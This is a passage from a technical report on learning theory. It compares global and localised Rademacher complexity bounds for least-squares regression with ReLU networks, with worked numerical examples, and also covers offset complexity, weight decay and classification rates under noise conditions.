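| Variation space | $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Hölder class, $\alpha < (d+3)/2$ | $n^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$ | $n^{-2\alpha/(d+3+2\alpha)}$ |

"Global" means that the complexity is that of the whole class of networks.

In the Hölder row, the Rademacher rate for functions of $d$ variables is the minimax (best possible) rate for functions of $d+3$ variables. Reaching a squared error of $e$ takes $e^{-(d+2\alpha)/(2\alpha)}$ samples at the minimax rate, and the Rademacher rate multiplies this by $e^{-3/(2\alpha)}$. For functions with slope at most 1 and a squared error of 0.01, the factor is 1,000 in every dimension. The number of samples rises from $10^5$ to $10^8$ when $d = 3$, and from $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ when $d = 10$. The factor is larger for rougher functions, and at $\alpha = 1/2$ it is a million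 for the same error.

For the variation space, the gap depends strongly on the dimension. These are the values at a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| $d$ | Minimax rate | Global Rademacher bound | Lower bound for linear methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000016 | 0.001 | 0.000032 |
| 5 | 0.00020 | 0.001 | 0.0056 |
| 10 | 0.00041 | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.00090 | 0.001 | 0.67 |

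The Rademacher bound exceeds the minimax rate by a factor of $n^{3/(4d+6)}$. At $n = 10^6$, this factor is 63 in one dimension, 2.5 in ten dimensions and 1.1 in a hundred. With $d = 100$, it reaches 10 only when $n$ exceeds $10^{135}$. The factor shrinks because $p$ approaches 2 as $d$ grows, so the minimax rate approaches the Rademacher rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

Barron and Klusowski (2018), in *Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks*, found a similar result for deep networks with limits on the total weight along their paths. They proved an upper bound on the squared error of order $\sqrt{L^3 \log d / n}$, where $L$ is the depth, and lower bounds that come close to it in high dimension. In that setting, the $n^{-1/2}$ rate is mostly due to the difficulty of the problem rather than a loose bound.

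The last column of the table comes from Parhi and Nowak, who proved that no linear method, meaning one whose predictions are linear in the outputs $Y_i$, can achieve a rate faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ over the variation space. Kernel regression is one such method. When $d > 3$, even the slow Rademacher rate is faster than this, so the loose proof is enough to show that networks can outperform kernels on these targets.

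The bound with the $n^{-1/2}$ rate has one factor of $\log n$, while Yang and Zhou's own proof of the optimal rate, which counts neurons, has four. So in one dimension, with every constant set to 1, the bound with the slower rate is smaller at every sample size from 4 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$.

### The proof allows for functions that least squares would not choose

Estimating a mean is the simplest example of the loss. Let the target be $h = 0$, let the noise be Gaussian with variance 1, and let the class consist of the constants $c \in [-1,1]$. The least-squares estimate is the average of the outputs, which is the average noise $\bar\eta$. We can ignore the limits at ±1 because $\bar\eta$ almost never reaches them. The excess risk is $\bar\eta^2$, which averages $1/n$, or 0.0001 at $n = 10{,}000$.

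The proof bounds this through the gap between the true and the training error. For a constant $c$ the gap is

$$L(c) - L_n(c) = \Big(1 - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \eta_i^2\Big) + 2c\,\bar\eta .$$

The bracket is the same for every $c$ and averages to zero. At the least-squares constant, $c = \bar\eta$, the other term is $2\bar\eta^2$, which averages 0.0002. But the proof replaces this constant with the worst one in the class, $c = 1$ or $c = -1$, where the term is $2|\bar\eta|$ and averages 0.016, 80 times as large. Least squares would give such a constant only if the average noise reached 1 or -1, a hundred standard errors from zero.

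The remaining factor of 2, between 0.0002 and the true excess risk of 0.0001, arises because the proof discards the term marked $\le 0$ in the previous section. In this example, that term is $L_n(\bar\eta) - L_n(0) = -\bar\eta^2$.

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, identified the global complexity's dependence on the whole function class as its main weakness. A learning algorithm tends to pick functions with small error, so it uses only a small part of the class.

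The difference matters because sampling fluctuations are much smaller near the target. Assume again that the outputs and predictions lie in $[-B,B]$. Least squares compares $f$ with $h$ through the difference of their losses,

$$(f(X)-Y)^2 - (h(X)-Y)^2 = (f(X)-h(X))\,(f(X)+h(X)-2Y).$$

The second factor has absolute value at most $4B$, so the mean square of the difference is at most $16B^2\|f-h\|_{L^2(\mu)}^2$. The average of the difference over $n$ samples has a standard deviation of at most $4B\|f-h\|/\sqrt n$. With $B = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this bound is 0.04 for a function at distance 1 from the target and 0.0004 for one at distance 0.01. The global proof uses the larger fluctuation for every function.

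Localisation uses this relation to recover faster rates by computing the complexity only over functions close to the target. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) is a recent example, for functions whose Fourier transforms satisfy a decay condition.

The same loss occurs in proofs that count parameters and put no limit on the weights. Jiao and colleagues give two bounds on the estimation error of deep ReLU networks, both in terms of the pseudo-dimension $v$ of the class, which grows with the number of parameters. Up to logarithms, the bound is of order $\sqrt{v/n}$ with a supremum over the whole class and $v/n$ with a localised argument. If $v/n = 0.01$, the first rate is 0.1 and the second is 0.01.

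With the same approximation theorem, the global version gives a rate of $n^{-2\alpha/(4\alpha+d)}$ for Hölder functions with $\alpha \ge 1$, and the localised version gives the minimax rate. In the example with slope at most 1 and $d = 3$, the global argument requires $10^7$ samples for an error of 0.01, compared with $10^8$ for the weight-based proof and an optimal number of $10^5$.

### No class gives a complexity below order $n^{-1/2}$

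A short calculation shows that neither a smaller class nor a better complexity bound avoids the problem. Suppose that $\mathcal F$ contains some function $f$ and its negative $-f$, and let $S = \sum_i \xi_i f(X_i)$, where the $\xi_i$ are the random signs. One of the two functions has agreement $|S|/n$ with the signs, so the empirical complexity is at least $\mathbb E|S|/n$.

Let $\|f\|_n$ be the root mean square of $f$ over the sample points. Since the signs are independent, $\mathbb E S^2 = n\|f\|_n^2$. Multiplying out the fourth power in the same way gives $\mathbb E S^4 \le 3n^2\|f\|_n^4$. Hölder's inequality connects these to the mean of $|S|$:

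$$\mathbb E S^2 \le (\mathbb E|S|)^{2/3}\,(\mathbb E S^4)^{1/3}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \widehat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F) \ge \frac{\mathbb E|S|}{n} \ge \frac{\|f\|_n}{\sqrt{3n}} .$$

This is a form of Khintchine's inequality. For the class of constant functions with values in $[-1,1]$, we can take $f = 1$. At $n = 10{,}000$ the lower bound is then 0.0058, not far below the exact complexity of 0.0080.

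The class doesn't need to be symmetric. For any two functions $f$ and $g$, the larger of two agreements equals their average plus half their difference in absolute value. The average has mean zero, so the same calculation gives

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F) \ge \frac{\|f-g\|_n}{2\sqrt{3n}} .$$

Any class that contains two functions a fixed distance apart therefore has a complexity of order at least $n^{-1/2}$. The previous section's lower bound for ReLU networks is sharper because it also grows with $M$.

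The minimax rate $n^{-2/(2+p)}$ is faster than the Rademacher bound's $n^{-1/2}$ exactly when the entropy exponent $p$ is below 2. The variation space always meets this condition. The Hölder class meets it when $\alpha > d/2$, and the gap then widens as the functions get smoother. For functions of one variable with four bounded derivatives, the minimax rate is $n^{-8/9}$. At a million samples that is about 0.0000046, over 200 times smaller than the Rademacher bound's 0.001.

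When $\alpha < d/2$, the minimax rate is slower than $n^{-1/2}$, so the $n^{-1/2}$ limit on the Rademacher bound does not cause the gap. With $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 3$, for example, the minimax rate is $n^{-2/5}$, but the Rademacher proof gives only $n^{-1/4}$. This gap comes from the size of the weights.

### Rough targets need large weights

In one dimension, the variation norm of a function is, up to constants, the total change in its slope. A zigzag on $[-1,1]$ with slopes of ±1 and teeth of height $\delta$ has about $1/\delta$ teeth, and its slope changes by 2 at each corner, so its norm is of order $1/\delta$. A network with a much smaller total weight has to flatten most of the teeth, with an error of order $\delta$. The zigzag belongs to the class of functions with slope at most 1 however small $\delta$ is, so no fixed $M$ is enough for every function in that class.

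For Hölder functions in $d$ dimensions, solving Yang and Zhou's approximation bound from the previous section for the weight shows that a squared error of $e$ takes

$$M = e^{-\frac{d+3-2\alpha}{4\alpha}}$$

up to constants. The estimation error is of order $M/\sqrt n$, so the required number of samples grows with the square of $M$. With $\alpha = 1$, $d = 3$ and $e = 0.01$, the weight bound is 100. If $M = 1$ were enough, $10^4$ samples would bring the estimation error down to 0.01, but with $M = 100$ it takes $10^8$. In ten dimensions $M$ is about 316,000, and the requirement rises to $10^{15}$ samples.

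Large weights do not necessarily make a class hard to learn. In the three-dimensional example, about 1,000 neurons with a total weight of 100 approximate the target to within 0.01. At $10^5$ samples, the Rademacher estimate for this class is $100/\sqrt{10^5} \approx 0.32$. In the proof that counts neurons, the number of neurons divided by the number of samples determines the estimation error, up to logarithms, and here that ratio is only 0.01.

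For one hidden layer, a better approximation theorem could not reduce the weights, because Yang and Zhou's theorem already has the best possible order in $M$. They conjecture that the same is true for any fixed depth. For deeper networks, it is known only that the squared error over the Hölder class cannot fall below order $M^{-4\alpha/(d-2\alpha)}$, whereas the theorem achieves $M^{-4\alpha/(d+3-2\alpha)}$.

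Suppose that some deep networks did reach this lower limit, for $\alpha < d/2$. Balancing the approximation error against $M/\sqrt n$ would then give

$$M = n^{\frac{d-2\alpha}{2(d+2\alpha)}}, \qquad M^{-\frac{4\alpha}{d-2\alpha}} = \frac{M}{\sqrt n} = n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{d+2\alpha}},$$

which is the minimax rate. For rough targets, then, the global complexity does not by itself rule out an optimal bound. The three extra dimensions in the Hölder rate come from the weight that networks need to approximate rough functions. If the conjecture is right, adding a fixed number of layers does not help, and a faster rate needs a different way of bounding the estimation error. Yang and Zhou left open whether over-parameterised networks can achieve the minimax rate for Hölder functions at all.

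### The complexity measures the worst deviation correctly

None of this means that Rademacher complexity is a poor measure of what it was designed to measure. Let $\mathcal G_0$ be the class of loss functions with their expectations subtracted, and put absolute value bars around the sum in the definition of the complexity. Then

$$\tfrac12\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal G_0) \;\le\; \mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|L(f)-L_n(f)\big| \;\le\; 2\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal G_0).$$

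The right-hand inequality is symmetrisation, and the left-hand one is desymmetrisation, whose proof reverses the ghost-sample argument. A centred loss $g(Z_i) - \mathbb E g$ is the average of $g(Z_i) - g(Z_i')$ over the ghost point $Z_i'$, so replacing the centred loss with this difference cannot decrease the expected supremum. The random signs can then be dropped, because swapping $Z_i$ and $Z_i'$ does not change their joint distribution. This leaves the gap between two sample averages. Each average is within its worst deviation of the true mean, so the expected gap is at most twice the expected worst deviation.

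The complexity of the centred losses is therefore within a factor of 2 of the worst deviation, in either direction, for every class and every sample size. The proof loses the optimal rate at the step where it uses this worst deviation to bound the excess risk of a single function, the one with the smallest training error.

The worst deviation does have the right order in $n$ for predicting a network's error on new data from its training error. Even for one fixed function, the training error is an average of $n$ random terms and differs from its expectation by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$. In the mean example, the training error of the constant 0 is the average of the $\eta_i^2$. At $n = 10{,}000$ its standard deviation is 0.014, which is 140 times the excess risk of least squares. This fluctuation is the same for all the constants, so it cancels when least squares compares them. It does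 not cancel when predicting the error on new data, so no proof technique can make that prediction accurate to better than order $n^{-1/2}$.

A bound on the worst deviation holds for every function in the class at once, so it applies to any trained network that satisfies the norm constraint, even if gradient descent did not find the minimum. The excess risk bounds in this section assume an exact minimiser.

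A small deviation does not guarantee a small error. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that such bounds can rule out overfitting, where error on new data is much higher than training error, but not underfitting, where training error is itself high. A class with small complexity may contain no good approximation to the target, and choosing a class that does requires assumptions about the target that the complexity bound does not supply.

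## Can a localised Rademacher complexity close the gap?

Localised Rademacher complexity can often close the gap for regression with squared loss. It takes the worst case over functions near the target instead of over the whole class. The distance between the learned function and the target isn't known in advance, so the proof has to bound that distance and the complexity together.

### Shrinking the ball

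Let $e = \|\hat f_n - h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)}$ be the excess risk, and suppose for now that $h$ lies in the class $\mathcal F$. Least squares guarantees $L_n(\hat f_n) \le L_n(h)$, and so

$$e \le \big[L(\hat f_n) - L(h)\big] - \big[L_n(\hat f_n) - L_n(h)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the gap between a true average and a sample average for one function, which lies in the ball of squared radius $e$ around $h$. Let $\psi(r)$ bound the largest such gap over the ball of squared radius $r$. Then $e \le \psi(e)$. Symmetrisation and contraction work on the ball exactly as they did on the whole class, so on average we can take

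$$\psi(r) = 8B\; \mathfrak R\big(\{f - h : f \in \mathcal F,\ \|f-h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} \le r\}\big).$$

The complexity on the right is the local Rademacher complexity.

Suppose that $\mathcal F$ is star-shaped around $h$, meaning that it contains the whole segment from $h$ to each of its functions. We can then shrink any function in a large ball towards $h$ until it fits in a smaller one, so the complexity falls no faster than the radius, and $\psi(r)/\sqrt r$ never increases with $r$. Such a $\psi$ has exactly one positive fixed point $r^*$, and $\psi(r) < r$ for all $r > r^*$. The excess risk $e$ satisfies $e \le \psi(e)$, so it is at most $r^*$.

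This argument needs a bound on the gap itself, but $\psi$ only bounds the average gap. McDiarmid's inequality, which the global proof uses, allows the gap to exceed its average by order $n^{-1/2}$ however small the ball is, and that would bring back the slow rate. A variance condition and Talagrand's inequality together avoid this. The condition requires the variance of the loss difference between $f$ and $h$ to be at most a constant times the excess risk of $f$. For squared loss the excess risk is $\|f-h\|^2$, so the calculation in the previous section proves the condition with constant $16B^2$. Talagrand's inequality, which takes the variance into account, then limits how far the gap can exceed its average to order $\sqrt{r/n} + 1/n$, which shrinks with the ball.

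Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization*, describes the argument as iterative. It starts with a ball that contains the whole class. The global bound implies that the learned function lies in a smaller ball with high probability. Applying the bound again to that ball gives a smaller one still, and so on.

This converges quickly for the constant functions $c \in [-1,1]$ with target $h = 0$. The ball of squared radius $r$ contains the constants up to $\sqrt r$, so its complexity is $\sqrt r$ times that of the whole class, or $0.008\sqrt r$ at $n = 10{,}000$. If we leave out the factor $8B$ and start from $r = 1$, the successive bounds are 0.0080 (the global bound), 0.00071, 0.00021 and 0.00012, and they approach $r^* = 2/(\pi n) \approx 0.000064$. The true excess risk, with noise of variance 1, is 0.0001. Each step replaces the ratio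 $r/r^*$ with its square root, so a few steps are enough even from a very poor starting point.

A complete proof must also account for $e$ being random. Bartlett and colleagues (2005) divide the class into shells, each with four times the squared radius of the one before, and scale the functions in each shell down to the size of the innermost ball. Because $\psi$ grows no faster than $\sqrt r$, the contributions of the outer shells form a geometric series, and together the shells contribute at most five times as much as the ball.

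The localised bound has large constants. If the outputs and predictions lie in $[0,1]$ and the class consists of combinations of $D$ fixed functions, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues gives an excess risk of at most $705D/n + 49x/n$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-x}$. The global argument gives $4\sqrt{D/n}$ on average, so the localised bound is smaller only when there are more than about 31,000 samples per dimension. Bartlett and colleagues didn't try to optimise the 705, which they attribute to the loss class not being star-shaped. With a star-shaped class the constant would have been 7, and the threshold about three samples per dimension.

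They also showed how to estimate the fixed point from the data by drawing the ball around the learned function and measuring distances at the sample points. The estimate has the same order as the true fixed point with high probability, although the proven factor between them can reach 3,969.

### Two kinds of class

The rate depends on how quickly the complexity falls as the ball shrinks. For combinations of $D$ fixed functions, choose a basis $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_D$ that is orthonormal under $\mu$ and write $f - h = \sum_j c_j\phi_j$. The ball is then the set $\sum_j c_j^2 \le r$, and the best agreement with the signs is $\sqrt r$ times the length of the vector with entries $\frac1n\sum_i \xi_i\phi_j(X_i)$. Each entry has variance $1/n$, so up to constants

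$$\psi(r) = \sqrt{\frac{rD}{n}}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad r^* = \frac Dn .$$

With $D = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the global value (at $r = 1$) is 0.1 and the fixed point is 0.01.

For a class with entropy exponent $p$, we use chaining, which approximates each function through a series of finer and finer covers. Moving from one cover to the next at scale $\varepsilon$ changes the function by about $\varepsilon$, and the number of possible changes has a logarithm of order $\varepsilon^{-p}$. The best of $m$ functions of size $s$ agrees with random signs to at most $s\sqrt{2\log m/n}$. The scale $\varepsilon$ therefore contributes about

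$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^{-p}}{n}} = \frac{\varepsilon^{1-p/2}}{\sqrt n} .$$

When $p < 2$, the contributions shrink as the covers get finer, and the coarsest scale, which is the radius $\sqrt r$ of the ball, dominates the sum. Hence

$$\psi(r) = \frac{r^{(2-p)/4}}{\sqrt n}, \qquad r^{(2+p)/4} = n^{-1/2}, \qquad r^* = n^{-2/(2+p)} .$$

This is the minimax rate. A bound in Koltchinskii's paper has the same form, and its second term is of order $n^{-2/(2+p)}$, so it leaves the fixed point unchanged. When $p > 2$, the finest scales dominate, and shrinking the ball no longer helps.

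The variation space has $p = 2d/(d+3)$, so $2/(2+p) = (d+3)/(2d+3)$, the optimal exponent. In five dimensions with a million samples and constants set to 1, the iteration first gives 0.001, the global value from the earlier table. The next two steps give 0.00027 and 0.00021, which closes nearly all of the gap to the table's minimax value of 0.00020, where the iteration converges.

### Over-parameterised ReLU networks

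To use this for networks of any width, one needs a local complexity bound in which the width does not appear. Yang and Zhou proved one for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with total weight at most $M$. If $\delta \le M$ is the radius of the ball, measured at the sample points, the local complexity is at most of order

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{\delta}{M}\right)^{3/(d+3)},$$

up to a factor of $\sqrt{\log(nM/\delta)}$.

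At $\delta = M$ this becomes the global bound $M/\sqrt n$, up to the logarithm. The bound holds uniformly over sample points in the unit ball, including for infinitely wide networks.

The bound does not depend on the width because a wide network with small total weight is always close to a narrow one. An approximation theorem shows that about $(M/\varepsilon)^{2d/(d+3)}$ neurons are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of any function in $\mathcal F_\sigma(M)$. Describing these neurons to the required precision takes information proportional to their number, up to logarithmic factors, which bounds the entropy of the whole class. Chaining then turns this entropy bound into a bound on the localised Rademacher complexity.

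Yang and Zhou then bound the error of least squares in three steps. The first treats the sample points as fixed. In the simplest case, with $h$ in the class, comparing the training errors of $\hat f_n$ and $h$ gives

$$\|\hat f_n - h\|_n^2 \le \frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n \eta_i\,\big(\hat f_n(X_i) - h(X_i)\big).$$

If the distance on the left is $\delta^2$, the right-hand side is about at most twice the local complexity at radius $\delta$, with the noise $\eta_i$ in place of the random signs. The fixed point again limits $\delta$. When $h$ is outside the class, the result is

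$$\|\hat f_n - h\|_n^2 \le 3\,\|f-h\|_n^2 + 32\,\delta_n^2$$

for any network $f$ in the class, where $\delta_n$ is the fixed point.

The second step passes from the sample points to the distribution $\mu$. For every function $g$ in a bounded, star-shaped class, $\|g\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} \le 2\|g\|_n^2 + \epsilon_n^2$ with high probability, where $\epsilon_n$ is another fixed point of the same order. This is a form of norm equivalence at the sample points, with a small allowance for functions close to zero. The last step adds the approximation error. Up to logarithms,

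$$\|\hat f_n - h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} \lesssim \inf_{f}\|f-h\|^2_{\infty} + M^{\frac{2d}{2d+3}}\, n^{-\frac{d+3}{2d+3}},$$

where predictions are clipped to $[-B,B]$, $f$ ranges over the networks in the class, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest error at any input.

For targets in $\mathcal F_\sigma(1)$, $M$ can be any constant of at least 1, and the width $N$ must be at least of order $n^{d/(2d+3)}$, with no upper limit. For $d = 9$ and $n = 10{,}000$, $n^{d/(2d+3)}$ is about 52 neurons. The excess risk is then of order $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}\log n$, and the probability that this bound fails falls faster than any power of $n$. The theorem assumes bounded outputs, although Yang and Zhou note that the proof extends to some unbounded noise, including Gaussian.

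For Hölder targets with $\alpha < (d+3)/2$, we again choose $M$ to make the estimation error equal to the squared approximation error of wide networks:

$$M^{\frac{2d}{2d+3}}\,n^{-\frac{d+3}{2d+3}} = M^{-\frac{4\alpha}{d+3-2\alpha}} .$$

Collecting the powers of $M$ on one side gives

$$M^{\frac{2(d+3)(d+2\alpha)}{(2d+3)(d+3-2\alpha)}} = n^{\frac{d+3}{2d+3}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M = n^{\frac{d+3-2\alpha}{2(d+2\alpha)}} .$$

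Putting this back into the approximation error gives $n^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$, the minimax rate. The width must be at least of order $n^{d/(d+2\alpha)}$.

For one hidden layer and $\alpha < (d+3)/2$, this settles the question that Yang and Zhou's first paper left open. With $10^5$ samples and functions of three variables with slope at most 1, the global proof balances its two errors at $M \approx 18$, where each is 0.056, while the localised proof balances them at $M = 100$, where each is 0.01. At any given $M$, localisation divides the global estimate $M/\sqrt n$ by $(M\sqrt n)^{3/(2d+3)}$, so it improves the estimate most when the weights are large, where the global bound was worst.

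Localisation works here even though this Hölder class has an entropy exponent of 3, because the estimator searches $\mathcal F_\sigma(M)$, whose exponent stays below 2 for every $M$. The roughness of the target affects only the size of $M$.

For smoother Hölder functions, with $\alpha > (d+3)/2$, the class lies inside the variation space, and the theorem gives only the variation-space rate. In one dimension with four bounded derivatives, that rate is $n^{-4/5}$, slower than the minimax rate of $n^{-8/9}$.

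### Weight decay

The theorem limits the total weight directly, but in practice people usually add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. For one hidden layer the two are closely related. Multiplying a neuron's outer weight $a$ by a positive number and dividing its inner weights $w$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Half the sum of squares, $\frac12(a^2 + \|w\|^2)$, is at least $|a|\,\|w\|$, with equality when $|a| = \|w\|$. For example, a neuron with $a = 4$ and $\|w\| = 1$ has a penalty of 8.5, and rescaling both to 2 reduces it to 4. A network that minimises the penalised error therefore has $|a| = \|w\|$ at every neuron, so its penalty is proportional to its total weight.

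Parhi and Nowak used this to analyse weight decay through the variation space. They considered least squares over all functions whose variation norm, leaving out any linear part, is at most $C$. Some solution of this infinite-dimensional problem is a network with at most $n - d - 1$ neurons plus a linear function. A network of width $n$ trained with weight decay to a global minimum can therefore represent a solution. With Gaussian noise of variance $V^2$, the average squared error at the sample points is at most of order

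$$C^{\frac{2d}{2d+3}}\left(\frac{V^2}{n}\right)^{\frac{d+3}{2d+3}}$$

up to logarithms, and for large $n$ the same rate holds over the whole unit ball when the inputs are uniform. In one dimension it is $n^{-4/5}$, which locally adaptive splines also achieve.

The right strength for the penalty depends on $C$ and on the data, and Parhi and Nowak give no formula for it. Yang and Zhou prove that, for targets in the variation space, a penalty coefficient of order $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}\log n$ gives the optimal rate up to logarithms at a global minimum. They have a similar result for Hölder targets.

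The difficulty in their proof is that a penalised network has no fixed weight limit. Comparing it with the zero network shows only that its total weight is at most $B^2$ divided by the penalty coefficient. In five dimensions, with a million samples and constants set to 1, this bound is about 360, while the target has norm 1. Comparing it instead with a network that approximates the target well shows that the total weight stays of order 1.

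### A penalty in place of the ball

In *Learning with Square Loss*, Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015) localise without a ball or a fixed point. They subtract a quadratic term from the agreement with the signs, which defines the offset Rademacher complexity:

$$\mathbb E_\xi \sup_{g}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big[\xi_i\, g(X_i) - c\, g(X_i)^2\big], \qquad c > 0 .$$

Here $g$ is a difference such as $f - h$. A function far from the target can agree well with the signs, but the quadratic term outweighs that agreement.

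The term comes from the geometry of least squares. If $\mathcal F$ is convex and contains $h$, the least squares solution is a projection of the data onto $\mathcal F$, and so

$$L_n(h) - L_n(\hat f_n) \ge \|\hat f_n - h\|_n^2 .$$

The global proof used only the fact that the left-hand side is not negative. Writing $Y_i = h(X_i) + \eta_i$ and rearranging gives

$$\|\hat f_n - h\|_n^2 \le \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[2\eta_i\, g(X_i) - g(X_i)^2\big], \qquad g = f-h .$$

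For the constant functions with target 0, the supremum is the largest value of $2c\bar\eta - c^2$ over $c$, which is $\bar\eta^2$. This equals the excess risk, which averages 0.0001 at $n = 10{,}000$, compared with 0.016 from the global proof.

Linear functions $w\cdot x$ in $D$ dimensions, with no limit on $w$, have infinite Rademacher complexity, because scaling up $w$ can increase their correlation with the random signs without limit. Their offset complexity is $D/(4cn)$ whenever the sample points span the space. For a finite class of $m$ functions, Liang and colleagues prove a bound of $\log m/(2cn)$. With $m = 1{,}000$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 1$, this bound is 0.00035, compared with 0.037 for the usual bound $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$ on functions with values in $[-1,1]$.

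Chaining also bounds the offset complexity. A single cover at radius $\gamma$, treated as a finite class, contributes about $\gamma^{-p}/n$, and chaining below that radius contributes $\gamma^{1-p/2}/\sqrt n$. Both terms equal $n^{-2/(2+p)}$ at $\gamma = n^{-1/(2+p)}$. At that radius $\gamma^2$ equals the entropy divided by $n$, which is the equation Yang and Barron used to find the minimax rate. Liang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the minimax excess loss in terms of the offset complexity, so for squared loss the offset complexity limits how well any estimator can do in the worst case.

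The method also handles unbounded functions and noise, which the contraction step rules out. But its high-probability version requires every function's average square over the sample points to be at least a fixed fraction of its true average square.

### When the best loss is zero

Global complexity can also give a fast rate, if the best achievable loss is small. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, bound the excess risk of the empirical minimiser for any non-negative loss whose slope changes at a limited rate. If $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class and $L^*$ the smallest expected loss in it, then up to constants and logarithms

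$$L(\hat f_n) - L^* \lesssim \sqrt{L^*}\,R_n + R_n^2 .$$

The reason is easiest to see for squared loss, whose slope $2|t - Y|$ is twice the square root of the loss. Among functions with loss near $r$, contraction contributes a factor of about $\sqrt r$ instead of a constant. If the best loss is zero, the fixed-point equation $r = \sqrt r\,R_n$ has solution $r = R_n^2$. If the best loss is $L^*$, the slope near the best function is about $2\sqrt{L^*}$, which gives the first term.

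The $n^{-1/2}$ floor from the previous section applies to $R_n$, but here the error is of order $R_n^2$, which can be as small as $1/n$. For ReLU networks with $M = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the complexity bound is 0.028 and its square is 0.0008.

In regression, though, $L^*$ is at least the noise variance $V^2$. With $V = 1$ the first term is $R_n$, and the bound is again of order $n^{-1/2}$. The second term dominates only when $V$ is below about $R_n$. The minimax rates in this report's tables assume a fixed noise level, so a rate of $1/n$ without noise doesn't contradict them.

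Bartlett and colleagues give a bound of the same shape, with the localised fixed point $r^*$ in place of $R_n^2$. The only property of the loss it uses is that the values lie between 0 and 1. They point out that the bound's slow rate is the best possible for noisy problems without further assumptions.

### When there is no gap to close

The fast rates above depend on the variance condition, which can fail, as it does in the standard example of classification. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.505 or 0.495, and we must predict the next flip after seeing 10,000. The losses of always predicting heads and always predicting tails differ by 1 on every flip, so their difference has variance almost 1, but the wrong choice raises the probability of error by only 0.01. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so majority vote picks the wrong side about 16% of the time,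 and its expected excess risk is 0.0016. If the gap between the two probabilities shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ as the number of flips $n$ grows, the excess risk also shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, and no other rule does better by more than a constant factor. The class contains only two functions, so its complexity does not cause the slow rate. By contrast, estimating the probability of heads from the same 10,000 flips with squared loss has an expected excess risk of only 0.000025.

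Between these extremes, the rate depends on how often the two labels are almost equally likely. The Tsybakov noise condition measures this with an exponent $s$. It requires that the probability of drawing an input whose two label probabilities differ by at most $t$ is at most of order $t^s$. The condition imposes no restriction when $s = 0$, and when $s = \infty$ the two label probabilities always differ by at least some fixed amount.

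Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, found the minimax rate under this condition. In the simplest case they cover, the label probability is a Hölder function with $\beta$ derivatives that depends on only $d_*$ of the inputs, and the optimal excess probability of error is

$$n^{-\frac{(s+1)\beta}{d_* + (s+2)\beta}} .$$

For $\beta = 1$ and $d_* = 3$, ignoring constants:

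| Noise exponent $s$ | Optimal rate | Value at a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 0.063 |
| 1 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.01 |
| 3 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.001 |
| $\infty$ | $n^{-1}$ | 0.000001 |

With $s = 0$ the exponent is $\beta/(d_*+2\beta)$, which is below 1/2 however smooth the label probability is. The $n^{-1/2}$ floor on the global complexity is then no obstacle, because the optimal rate is slower than that. Deep ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-t)$ where $t$ is the prediction times the label ±1, attain the optimal rate for every $s$ up to logarithms. Zhang and colleagues add that networks trained with the logistic loss may not attain it.

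Squared loss can also fail the variance condition if the class is not convex and does not contain the target. Suppose the class contains only the constants $-1$ and $1$, the target is the constant 0.01, and the noise has variance 1. The squared distance from the target is $0.99^2$ for $1$ and $1.01^2$ for $-1$, so the excess risk of choosing $-1$ over $1$ is 0.04, although the two functions are a distance of 2 apart. With 10,000 samples, least squares chooses $-1$ about 16% of the time, as in the coin example.

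Liang and colleagues avoid this with a second round of least squares over every segment that joins the first solution to another function in the class. In the example, the segment is the whole interval $[-1,1]$, so the second round finds a constant close to 0.01, with an expected squared error of about 0.0001. For general non-convex classes, the geometric inequality behind the offset complexity holds for this two-step estimator with a constant of 1/18 in place of 1.

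Network classes of limited width are not convex either. Sahoo, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions*, keep ordinary least squares and accept a weaker condition. Let $f^*$ be the best function in the class, $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ its squared distance from the target, and $\Delta$ the excess risk of $f$ over $f^*$. The distance from $f$ to the target is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \Delta}$, so the triangle inequality gives

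$$\|f - f^*\|^2 \le \big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}+\Delta}\big)^2 \le 2\Delta + 4\varepsilon_{\text{app}} .$$

In the example with two constants, the left-hand side is 4 and the right-hand side is 4.0004, so the additional term is necessary. Carrying it through the localised proof gives an excess risk of order $P/n$, where $P$ is the number of parameters, plus a multiple of $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$. The extra term does not worsen the rate if the approximation error is as small as the statistical error.

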